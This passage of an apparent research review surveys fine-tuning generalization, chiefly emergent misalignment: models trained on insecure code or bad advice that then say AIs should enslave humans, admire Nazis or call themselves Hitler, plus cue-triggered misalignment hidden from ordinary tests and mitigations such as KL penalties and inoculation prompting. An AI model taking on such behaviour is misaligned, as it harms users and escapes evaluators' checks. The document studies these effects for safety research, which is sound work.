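Yang and Park repeated the distillation experiment with Pythia, a family of openly released language models trained on ordinary English text. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (*PolyPythias*, 2025) had pre-trained the smaller Pythia models with nine additional seeds, giving ten versions of each of those sizes. Yang and Park used the versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters.

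The fine-tuning text stated which city each of 400 invented people lives in and which country each city is in. For 240 of the people, it also included the two-step question of which country they live in. The test was the same question about the other 160, and guessing would be right 5% of the time. After ordinary fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten smaller models and from 30% to 54% across the larger ones.

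The weakest of the smaller models scored 0.22 on average. Penalizing changes to its own activations in the tenth of its 12 layers raised this to 0.26, and copying a stronger model's activations in that layer raised it to 0.40. Copying the second layer added nothing beyond the penalty. These are the averages for two weak models of the larger size, at one of the three penalty strengths that Yang and Park tried:

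| Weak model (ordinary fine-tuning) | Layer, out of 24 | Penalty towards its own activations | Copying teacher A | Copying teacher B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (0.28) | 16 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| First | 20 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| First | 22 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Second (0.37) | 16 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Second | 20 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Second | 22 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

In the deep layers, copying another model's representation clearly helped more than preserving the model's own. Copying the other model's predictions again had little effect, even though the student and teacher then agreed on 92 to 96% of next tokens.

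These results do extend the work to natural-language models, but Yang and Park made several choices that made success more likely. After a trial with layers 8 and 12 and stronger penalties failed, they moved to deeper layers and weaker penalties. They chose as teachers the models that did best when fine-tuned with a penalty. Teacher A scored 0.48 in that test but only 0.30 after ordinary fine-tuning, no better than the weakest recipient in the same comparison. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten larger models had sudden jumps in pre-training loss and unusually low accuracy. Yang and Park don't identify their weak models, so one or both may have had a faulty pre-training run, which is a less interesting problem than an unlucky run.

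Standard probes would probably not have identified the good Pythia models. Van der Wal and colleagues probed for seven kinds of information, such as parts of speech and sentiment, and found similar F1 scores and description lengths across seeds. The same models agreed only moderately with one another in their answers to multiple-choice questions.

### How far the results extend

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) found that linear probes could recover the positions of real places from Llama 2's activations. But *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) describes the spatial information in language models as fragmented and only weakly used in their decisions. A real model also learns about a city from travel guides, news and timetables, and few tasks depend as directly on one piece of geometry as the angle task does. The city experiments are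 therefore good evidence that a representation can determine how a model generalizes, but they don't help much in estimating how often this happens in practice.

Chance may matter less in larger models. Park found that models trained on two or three of the geometric tasks had more similar representations than models trained on one, even if they had no task in common. Large language models train on an enormous variety of text, which may have a similar effect. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared Pythia models with up to 410 million parameters and found that, late in pre-training, predictions became more alike across seeds in the larger models but not in the smallest.

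Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, made 80 copies of each of two Qwen2.5 models. They replaced the last layers of each copy with random weights and retrained it on text that included some multiple-choice questions. The copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model split into two groups, one of which never learned to answer in the right format. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format.

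Yang and Park's own results don't show this trend. Accuracy varied more among the larger Pythia models than the smaller ones, though each model was fine-tuned only once and the two faulty runs may have widened the range. Models that make similar predictions may also respond differently to fine-tuning, since the poor models in the city world predicted ordinary text much as the good ones did. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current open models arrange sentences in broadly similar ways but differ in which sentences they place close together. Nobody has tested whether differences of that size change what a large model learns from fine-tuning.

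The 278 models would also allow a more direct test of the 2021 hypothesis than Yang and Park attempted. Their poor models had no single rival feature that a researcher could name and measure. A researcher could fine-tune each of the 278 models on labels that fit two features of a city equally well, such as being in the north and being in the east, and check whether the features' relative extractability predicts which one the model uses.

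## Harmful advice in one domain and misbehaviour in others

If a developer fine-tunes a chat model on thousands of medical questions, each with a dangerously wrong answer, the model could learn the rule "give bad medical advice" or the rule "be harmful". Both rules fit every training example, and they differ only on questions outside medicine, which the training data don't include. In many experiments, models have learned something close to the broader rule, and researchers call the result emergent misalignment.

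Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in early 2025. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, their co-author Evans (2025) described how they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on simple requests for Python code, paired with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. When they asked for its thoughts about humans and AI, it sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. It also gave dangerous advice and expressed admiration for the Nazis. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that about 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected for their interesting answers, and 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

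Several comparisons narrow down the cause. A model trained on secure code showed no such behaviour. A model trained on the same insecure code mostly didn't either when the users in the training examples had asked for insecure code, for example to teach a class. The original insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, so it was not simply more obedient. The effect also appeared in models that had only been pre-trained before this fine-tuning, so it doesn't depend on earlier training as a helpful assistant.

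*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 conference paper, notes that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. In an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans called the survey small and said he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect either.

### A model that learns only the narrow rule

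In the work behind that conference paper, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) asked why a model would learn the broader rule when the narrow one was enough. They used GPT-4o to write subtly bad advice on topics such as medicine. Every model they fine-tuned on this kind of data, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, became broadly misaligned. Fine-tuning on insecure code produces broad misalignment less reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that weaker models may not understand why an undisclosed flaw harms the user.

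After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Soligo and colleagues first tried to prevent the misaligned general answers by adding disambiguating examples, in this case good advice in other domains. These examples fit only the narrow rule of giving bad advice on medical questions alone. The model didn't learn this rule well from any mixture they tried. It still became broadly misaligned when bad medical advice made up only a sixth of the data. Removing the broad misalignment completely required diluting the bad advice 1:12, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

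They succeeded by penalizing changes in the model's behaviour on other topics:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{loss on bad medical advice} + \beta \times \text{KL divergence on other topics}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Soligo and colleagues calculated it on both good and bad answers to questions in other domains. A model that started to assign a higher probability to bad financial advice would therefore be penalised, even though no financial questions contributed to the ordinary loss.

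The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions. It could therefore learn the narrow rule, but ordinary fine-tuning had favoured the general one. With a weaker penalty, the model could look harmless on general questions because it had learned the general rule but expressed it too weakly to notice. Its broad misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that fine-tuning had made.

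### Efficiency, stability and effect on ordinary text

Soligo and colleagues compared the narrow and general solutions in three set-ups that changed only the network's middle layer. One added a vector of 5,120 numbers to the layer's activations. The other two used LoRA, one with a smaller version and one with a larger version.

The researchers call a solution efficient if it achieves a low loss with a small change to the model. To measure this, they took the learned parameters θ, multiplied them by various factors *s*, and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size:

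$$L(s\theta) \quad \text{against} \quad s\,\lVert\theta\rVert$$

The narrow solution typically needed a larger change to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general solution's. The general solution therefore fitted even the medical examples better.

Fine-tuning favours solutions that require only a small change to the model because it starts from the original model and moves in small steps. In the linear example used to explain the kernel account, the larger feature dominated because a small weight on it had a large effect. Similarly, if a model already has a direction in its activations that changes many answers from helpful to harmful, a small shift in that direction could reduce the loss on all 6,000 examples.

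For stability, the researchers measured how quickly the loss rose when they disturbed the learned parameters. They replaced each list of parameters *x* with

$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

where *y* is random noise at right angles to *x*. With ε = 0.6, for example, the new parameters are 0.8*x* + 0.6*y*. The loss of the narrow solution rose faster in all three set-ups. The researchers also removed the KL penalty from models that had learned the narrow rule and continued training on the medical data. These models became broadly misaligned. This is probably the strongest evidence of a preference, since the training started at the narrow solution and still left it.

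Last, they measured how much each solution changed the model's predictions on pre-training text for a given size of parameter change. The general solution changed them more. One interpretation is that the distinction between harmful and harmless characters helps predict a lot of ordinary text, so pre-training makes it prominent, while a character who gives harmful advice only about medicine is rare. Evans gave 80,000 Hours a similar explanation for insecure code. An assistant that is malicious when writing Python but ethical otherwise would be a very strange personality, and pre-training text would hardly contain it.

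This amounts to an argument about prior odds. If both rules give the training answers the same probability, an ideal Bayesian learner that initially favours broad malice will favour it just as strongly after training on any number of insecure programs.

Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, that they did not test whether the measures can predict anything, and that they did not run pre-training experiments to test their hypothesis about the role of pre-training. Their comparison also requires both solutions to exist already, whereas relative extractability can be measured before the main fine-tuning run.

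The timing of misalignment is harder to fit into this account. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during fine-tuning on insecure code and looked for the last one with no detectable misalignment. In the seven runs that eventually became misaligned, the model had made an average of 93% of its progress on the coding task by that checkpoint. DeepSeek-V3.1 got that far in eight of 40 steps. If the general rule is so much more efficient, we might expect it to appear sooner. Evans, however, reported that a gap between models trained on insecure and secure code was visible very early and grew gradually. The findings may be compatible, because Schreiber and Goldstein counted a checkpoint as safe if it showed no statistically significant difference from a model trained on secure code, so they could have missed a small early difference.

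### Whether a conditional rule is simply harder to learn

When Soligo and Turner published their results online, several readers replied that the outcome was unsurprising because "give bad medical advice", unlike "be harmful", requires the model to check whether the topic is medical. On this view, training would favour any behaviour that applies everywhere over the same behaviour restricted to one topic, whether or not the behaviour is harmful.

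The condition could raise the loss even if every training question is medical. In a toy calculation, each answer is a single choice, and a harmful model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.9 while a helpful model gives it 0.01. A model that is always harmful has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or 0.15 bits per answer. A model that is harmful only about medicine, and assigns a 95% probability to each question being medical, gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.856, so its loss is 0.23 bits. If it instead treats one question in 20 as certainly non-medical and the rest as certainly medical, its loss is 6.6 bits on each misclassified question and 0.48 bits on average.

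Another reader doubted that this would matter much, since models are good at recognising medical questions and could treat doubtful cases as medical. But some questions are borderline, such as one about jaw pain, which could be a dental problem. Someone also pointed out in a reply that the narrow model was trained with an extra penalty, so there was no reason to expect it to match the other model's training loss. This point weakens the efficiency result more than the stability result, because the narrow models also moved away from their solution once the penalty was removed.

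Experiments with harmless behaviour support the objection. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on short maths problems with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. The model then answered unrelated prompts in Spanish and capitals too, although it could have learned to do so only for maths.

If the objection is right, a conditional rule should also do better when its condition is easy to detect, and this seems to be true. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of ordinary questions. Soligo and colleagues' model needed far more good examples, probably because medical advice is much harder to tell apart from financial advice than Python code is from conversation.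 The models and the harmful data also differed, so this comparison is only suggestive.

However, a missing condition explains only part of the effect. Without its condition, "give bad medical advice" becomes "give bad advice", which doesn't explain why a model would admire Nazis. Some association between these behaviours must already exist in the model. Tan and colleagues trained a model to state unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it also became somewhat misaligned, although nothing in the data was harmful.

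The models that Dubiński and colleagues trained on mixed data had not learned the narrow rule either. The researchers asked the same ordinary questions again, this time with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. GPT-4o now gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time if insecure code had made up 20% of its training data, and 25.0% if it had made up 90%. There are therefore at least three rules to consider:

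| Rule | Ordinary question | Ordinary question in a coding format |
|---|---|---|
| Write insecure code | Harmless answer | Harmless answer |
| Be harmful | Harmful answer | Harmful answer |
| Be harmful when the prompt looks like code | Harmless answer | Harmful answer |

All three produce insecure code in response to the coding requests. Benign conversations in the training data rule out "be harmful" but not the other two. In another experiment, 20% of the training data was poisonous recipes for fish dishes, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. After fine-tuning on this data, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to be about a fishing trip.

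Ordinary test questions can't show whether a model has learned the narrow rule or the third rule in the table. Soligo and colleagues' narrow model got a perfect score on the general questions, but that score likewise doesn't show how the model would answer general questions with medical wording.

### Prediction from the starting model

If the general rule owes its advantage to pre-training, measurements of the model before harmful fine-tuning should help predict where misbehaviour will appear. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this on 12 combinations of model and harmful dataset. They ran the original model on the training prompts and averaged its activations. For each of 822 test prompts from real users, they then measured the distance from this average:

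$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h_x, \mu_{\text{train}})$$

where *h*ₓ is the list of activations for prompt *x* and μ is the average over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the prompts that had been closer to the training data. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73. Before fine-tuning it was only −0.07, so the nearby prompts were not simply ones that the original model had already answered badly.

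The figure makes individual answers look more predictable than they are. Li and colleagues averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the layer with the best correlation, although many other layers worked too. For three of the four datasets, all except insecure code, prompts close to the training data were also more open-ended, and so left more room for a harmful answer.

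The result suggests that "be harmful" is too simple a description of what the models learn. They become less harmful with distance from the training data, much as we would expect from the kernel account. When Li and colleagues instead instructed the original models to act evil, harmfulness was not consistently related to distance.

Li and colleagues also question whether different datasets teach the same general rule. Soligo and colleagues had found a similar direction in the activations of models trained on insecure code, medical advice or sports advice, with cosine similarities above 0.8. In Olmo 3.1, Li and colleagues found a similarity of 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. Removing the medical direction from a model trained on medical advice reduced misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing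 the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3%. The format of the data may be responsible. When the researchers rewrote advice as code and insecure code as advice, the code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average as the advice versions.

Distance did not predict the effect of small changes to a prompt, such as a random token at the end or a paraphrase. For these, Li and colleagues fitted a direction *v* to the harmfulness scores *y* of the fine-tuned model:

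$$v = \arg\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big((x_i-\mu_{\text{train}})\cdot w - y_i\big)^2 + \alpha\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Here *x*ᵢ is the original model's activations for test prompt *i*, and α limits the size of the weights. A new prompt's position along this direction correlated with harmfulness at between 0.33 and 0.75. Finding *v* requires fine-tuning the model and scoring its answers, so a developer can use the direction to predict the answers to new prompts, but not to check in advance whether the fine-tuning is safe.

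Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, used a similar method with the same limitation. They recorded activations for each test question before fine-tuning, measured their squared projections onto 150 random directions, and trained a sparse linear model to predict the scores after fine-tuning. It explained 20 to 50% of the variation between questions. Part of this may reflect the questions more than the model, because some questions are likely to get harmful answers from any misaligned model. Activations from an unrelated model would be a useful comparison.

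Zhang and colleagues also looked for an alternative to the general rule by trying different learning-rate schedules when fine-tuning on risky financial advice. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour at a similar or lower training loss. This result comes from one model and one dataset, but it fits Soligo and colleagues' finding that the narrow solution is hard to reach without a penalty.

The correlations above were found without changing the starting model, but Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) changed it in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, using a small model and an artificial language. Each task had two possible answers, A and B, such as the last and first steps of a sequence. The researchers varied how often B appeared in pre-training, trained the model to always give A, and then fine-tuned it to give B on one task in one domain. On the hardest task, B spread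 to other domains about 7% of the time when it had made up 32.5% of the pre-training answers, and about 15% of the time when it had made up all of them. On the easiest task, the rate stayed between 15% and 18%.

This is causal evidence that pre-training affects how far a behaviour spreads. Neither answer was harmful, so we can learn little from it about harm as a concept. *Alignment Pretraining* found no such consistent benefit from changing how real pre-training text portrays AI, but in the experiments on checkpoints, the same insecure code affected some starting points much more than others.

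Askin and colleagues' experiments with real language also help to describe the rule that models learn. They fine-tuned models on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sports, written as advice, tutoring, critiques or summaries. Misalignment spread more readily to a new topic than to a new kind of request, so a model trained on harmful medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave when tutoring someone in finance than when summarising a medical text.

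### Response length

Some reported effects may have a simpler cause. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. The first stage made the model broadly misaligned, as in earlier work. The safe advice appeared to realign the model after only 40 examples, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice.

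Rao and colleagues then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, the rapid and lasting repair largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Length had been a competing feature, because a model could fit the safe data partly by learning to write longer answers.

Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier papers suggest. Their results support this more strongly for the repair than for the misalignment, which they reproduced. Length is also unlikely to explain Soligo and colleagues' narrow model, because the examples used for the KL penalty were designed to match the medical ones in structure. But Rao and colleagues failed to reproduce an earlier finding that the LoRA weights change suddenly when misalignment begins, which is a reason to be cautious about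 using such changes as a warning sign.

### Changing which rule the model learns

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed concept ablation fine-tuning, which stops the model from using an unwanted concept while it trains. Researchers first find directions in the activations that represent the concept. During fine-tuning, they remove each such direction *v*, scaled to length 1, from the activations *h*:

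$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

The model then has to fit the training data in some other way. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction. Schreiber and Goldstein report that this reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models Casademunt and colleagues tested, which have 24 and 32 billion parameters. But someone has to interpret the directions separately for each model. Li and colleagues' result with insecure code also shows that removing an unsuitable direction can backfire.

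Inoculation prompting changes only the training prompts. Tan and colleagues added an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then left it out when they tested the model. Their simplest demonstration used the capitalised Spanish answers, which are ambiguous because every answer is both in Spanish and in capitals. Qwen2.5-7B trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" later answered in capitalised English 75% of the time under one neutral test prompt and 35% under another. When trained with an instruction to use capitals instead, it answered in ordinary Spanish at least 96% of the time.

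Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the behaviour less surprising, so there is less pressure during training to change the model in general. Suppose a harmful answer has a probability *p* of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.6 with it. For a single choice, the initial push on the answer's score is proportional to 1 − *p*, which is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.4 with it. The model can fit the data by following the instruction slightly better, without becoming more harmful when the instruction is absent.

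The meaning of the instruction matters. For insecure code, "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced misalignment, and so did a longer prompt telling the model that its code often has a subtle error. The longer prompt stopped working when Tan and colleagues removed the mention of errors but kept most of the other wording. In another test, they first taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well at reducing Spanish as the direct instruction. A matching prompt for "Alice", who used capitals, worked less well.

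Schreiber and Goldstein report that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers et al., 2025) also examines whether models still learn the capabilities the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

But the harmful behaviour can return with the right cue. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset that made it call itself Hitler in 31% of its answers about its name. Without a system prompt, seven of ten inoculated models did this in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, and even a prompt with the opposite meaning sometimes triggered the behaviour. Cues were less effective when a model had trained on its own answers. In a test with deliberately false answers to trivia questions, such a model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared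 with 21.6% for a model trained on another model's answers.

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies the intervention before fine-tuning, so the starting model is different. After fine-tuning on risky advice, the misalignment rate outside the training domain was 0.17 for one model with the intervention and 0.41 for a model without it. Within the domain, the rates were 0.21 and 0.49. Inoculation prompting did better within the domain and about equally well outside it, but the midtraining result is direct evidence that changing a language model before fine-tuning can change how far it generalizes from harmful advice.

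## Forecasting behaviour before training

A developer can forecast with relative extractability only if they already know which two features will compete. Before fine-tuning, the developer usually has only the dataset, the starting model and specific worries, such as the model becoming more flattering or less safe. Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 are designed for this situation. Most use the starting model's activations to estimate how much a dataset will change a behaviour the developer names.

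### Projecting the data onto a trait

In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Chen, Arditi and colleagues represent a trait such as sycophancy as a direction in a model's activations. They average the activations over responses that show the trait, do the same for responses that show its opposite, and subtract. To estimate what a dataset will teach, they compare its responses with the ones the model would have written to the same prompts:

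$$\text{predicted shift} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(h(x_i,y_i)-h(x_i,y_i')\big)\cdot v$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *y*ᵢ is the dataset's response to prompt *x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ′ is the model's own response, and *v* is the trait direction.

Subtracting the model's own average matters because training on flattering text changes a model little if it already flatters. If a dataset's responses average 3.0 along the direction and the model's own responses average 2.8, the predicted shift is only 0.2. A milder dataset that averages 1.5 would have a predicted shift of 1.3 for a model whose own responses average 0.2.

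Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026), in *Where do LLM values come from?*, tested forecasts of this kind on 265 values at once, such as "goal orientation" and "trauma responsiveness". They measured the values using answers to 43,960 questions, each of which sets two values against each other. They then ranked the values by the projection of the training data and compared this ranking with the changes fine-tuning produced. Some of their models were trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely than the rejected one. For these models, they subtracted the rejected response instead of the model's own response.

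*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a shorter version of the same work, reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between forecast and outcome for the DPO stage of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct. This is less impressive than it looks, because most of the change came from the model refusing fewer requests, and many of the values are associated with refusal. For example, the answer that best respects intellectual property is often a refusal to copy something. A forecaster who knew only that refusals would become rarer could therefore have got much of the ranking right. The projection did at least predict the direction of the change, which a list of refusal-related values cannot do.

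Sun and colleagues also compared activations with text embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text without using the model under study. Embeddings worked better for supervised fine-tuning and activations for DPO. An exception was fine-tuning on buggy code, which weakened some safety-related values. The embeddings represented only ordinary coding text and gave no useful forecast, while the activations gave a moderately good one. Forecasting such an effect should require the model, since the effect depends on what the model associates with bad code.

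The forecasts took little compute, because 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same ranking as all of it. But they only provide rankings, and a positive projection does not show that a value will increase, because the value directions share a large component that many datasets may align with. The method also did not predict how badly three Llama models would behave after fine-tuning on harmful advice. Sun and colleagues built the value directions from example answers in their own evaluation, so the forecasts might be less accurate on other evaluations.

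### Adding the data to the model's activations

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, proposed a method that doesn't need a trait direction. They run the starting model on the training examples and average its activations at the last token of each. They then add this average to the activations while the same model answers test questions:

$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

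where *a* is the list of activations for the test question at layer *l*, *h*ᵢ is the list for training example *i*, and α sets the strength. The model's answers under this influence are the forecast. Wang and colleagues call the method Manipulating Data Features. On Qwen3-14B, a forecast took about 450 seconds of processor time, while fine-tuning took 1,700 to 2,500.

They tested it on datasets that teach a preference through apparently unrelated text, as in subliminal learning. People and language models had removed anything connected to the preference, and neither a keyword search nor GPT-4o found a problem in what was left. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named the target when asked for its favourite animal, place or leader:

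| Target | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were close. The forecast for Reagan was in the right direction but missed nearly all of the change, and the forecast for New York was in the wrong direction. The average error was 40.5 percentage points, compared with 46 for always predicting no change. On a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, the forecast for pandas was 23.2% and the outcome was 63.4%.

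The hidden preference probably did not cause the drop in New York's rate, because the rate also dropped, to 0.8%, after fine-tuning on ordinary data that Wang and colleagues used for comparison. Something common to both fine-tuning runs must have reduced it, and the average activation did not capture that effect.

The choice of α is a more serious problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Where they also give results for individual settings, "best" seems to mean the highest rate, even if another setting came closer to the fine-tuned model's rate. For one dataset, they reported the 52.1% from α = 2, although α = 1 gave 46.9% and the fine-tuned model's rate was 44.85%. The model is unchanged at α = 0, so the highest rate can't be lower than the original one, apart from sampling noise. The method used this way could not have forecast the fall for New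 York, whatever the activations contained.

A different α would not have fixed the Reagan forecast. In tests that averaged anywhere from 4 to 256 training examples, the rate peaked at 18% to 21%. At α = 3 it fell again because the model began to produce nonsense. Fine-tuning can strengthen a preference over many small steps while keeping the model coherent, which adding one fixed vector apparently cannot do.

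Wang and colleagues also forecast how often Qwen3-14B would give unsafe responses to attack prompts. Before fine-tuning, the rate was 40.75%.

| Training data | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, some about safety | 47.25% | 41.85% |
| Harmless instructions, none about safety | 52.10% | 44.85% |
| Secure code | 45.05% | 47.85% |
| Insecure code | 44.85% | 45.40% |

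All four forecasts correctly showed an increase, but their average error was 4.0 points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. For the instructions that included safety topics, *subtracting* twice the average activation raised the unsafe rate to 48.0%, slightly more than adding it did. Part of that forecast may therefore come from disturbing the model, regardless of what the data contain. Results for the other set of instructions fit the method's assumption, with an unsafe rate of 52.1% after adding and 40.35% after subtracting.

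The model's activations provide better evidence for the underlying idea. Wang and colleagues translated them into predicted words and found that text from the New York dataset made "New York City" more likely than ordinary text did, with the difference growing at later positions. The activations therefore contained signs of the preference that readers had missed. Predicting the size of the effect from these signs remains an open problem. As Sun and colleagues point out, a user of the method must also already suspect the right behaviour in order to ask about it, such as a preference for pandas.

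### Forecasting from one value to another

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, studied how training a model to follow one value changes how closely it follows others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave. They fine-tuned four base models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on each of 49 of these values separately, once with DPO and once with supervised fine-tuning, and tested each resulting model on all 66.

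If a model acted on a value in a share *a* of test scenarios before fine-tuning and *a*′ afterwards, the effect is

$$G = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a'-a}{1-a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2mm] \dfrac{a'-a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% closes half of the remaining gap and gives 0.5, while a fall from 60% to 30% gives −0.5. In each scenario the model must choose between two values, so *G* reflects priorities, and a model can't move towards every value at once.

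To make the forecast, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a list of numbers, measured the similarity of every pair, and checked whether training on one value had more effect on the values similar to it. The representations included trait directions of the kind Chen and colleagues use, and the direction in which a training step would push the activations. The best activation-based method had a rank correlation of 0.45 with *G*. Embeddings of the values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05, so the similarity of two descriptions barely predicts whether training on one value affects the other. The same embedding model did better on example responses than on descriptions.

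No similarity measure could have reached a correlation of 1, because similarity is the same in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated a ceiling of 0.89 by comparing each table of effects with a symmetrical version of itself. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about a fifth of the variation in ranks, and the ceiling for about four fifths, so most of the variation a similarity measure could predict remains unexplained.

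This is still a cleaner test than the forecasts about pandas and Reagan. It covers thousands of pairs, and the researchers built the representations from general examples of each value, without using the training data or the test scenarios.

The forecasts may depend little on the particular model. Liu and colleagues compared the similarities between values across their base models and training methods and found an average rank correlation of 0.84. But Yang and Park's small transformers generalized very differently even though they differed only in their pre-training seed. Perhaps large models learn similar relations between common human values because so much text describes them, while the relative position of two groups of artificial cities is easier to get wrong.

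Liu and colleagues then used the similarities to forecast how well a model would keep to its values after they inserted a reply that violated those values into the conversation. They trained Qwen3-8B on each of 64 random sets of six values. Models trained on more similar values kept to them better, with a correlation of 0.43. For similarity between descriptions, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

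### Using worked examples in place of training

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its parameters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE as a Crystal Ball*, use it to imitate fine-tuning with less compute and forecast which other skills a dataset will affect.

Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to respond to one recognisable concept. The forecast has two steps:

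1. Run the model on training questions with and without two worked examples in the prompt, and pick the 100 features that the examples change most.
2. Run the model on questions from another subject, with and without five worked examples from that subject, and measure how much those same 100 features change.

If *D* is the set of 100 features and *h*ⱼ is the activity of feature *j*, the score for a subject is the average over its questions of

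$$\sum_{j\in D}\big(h_j(\text{examples},x)-h_j(x)\big)^2$$

A high score means the subject uses the features that training is likely to alter. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* presents a similar hypothesis, that fine-tuning changes a model's answers to a prompt more when the prompt's activations overlap with those of the training prompts.

Worked examples approximate the effect of fine-tuning reasonably well. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 817 mathematics problems, 57 of the 100 features that changed most were among the 100 predicted from the worked examples. Choosing 100 features at random from 16,000 would give fewer than one match on average, although a fairer baseline would draw only from features active on mathematical text. The overlap was much smaller when the researchers used raw activations without the autoencoder.

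Zhang and colleagues then compared the scores with changes in accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a test with questions from 14 subjects. For three models fine-tuned on the mathematics problems, the correlations were above 0.75. The correlation was 0.77 for training on code and 0.71 for training on conversations about mental health.

These correlations are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the subjects whose accuracy had changed most and least. Leaving out the middle of a range usually raises a correlation, and nobody could make that selection before training. Engineering accuracy also fell the most in all three models (9% to 12%), so some of the pattern may come from the subject rather than the model. Physics is a better test of whether a model-specific measurement adds anything, since accuracy there fell by more than 5% in Llama and Qwen but only 0.5% in Gemma.

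The score is a sum of squares, so it can forecast how much accuracy will change but not whether it will rise or fall. This limitation mattered little after the mathematics training, when accuracy fell in nearly every subject, but it would matter more to a developer who wants to know whether a dataset helps.

The method did poorly when Zhang and colleagues trained a model with reinforcement learning. The correlation became strong again when they replaced the predicted features with the ones that had actually changed, but finding those features requires the trained model. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning is harder to imitate with worked examples because it doesn't give the model correct answers to learn from.

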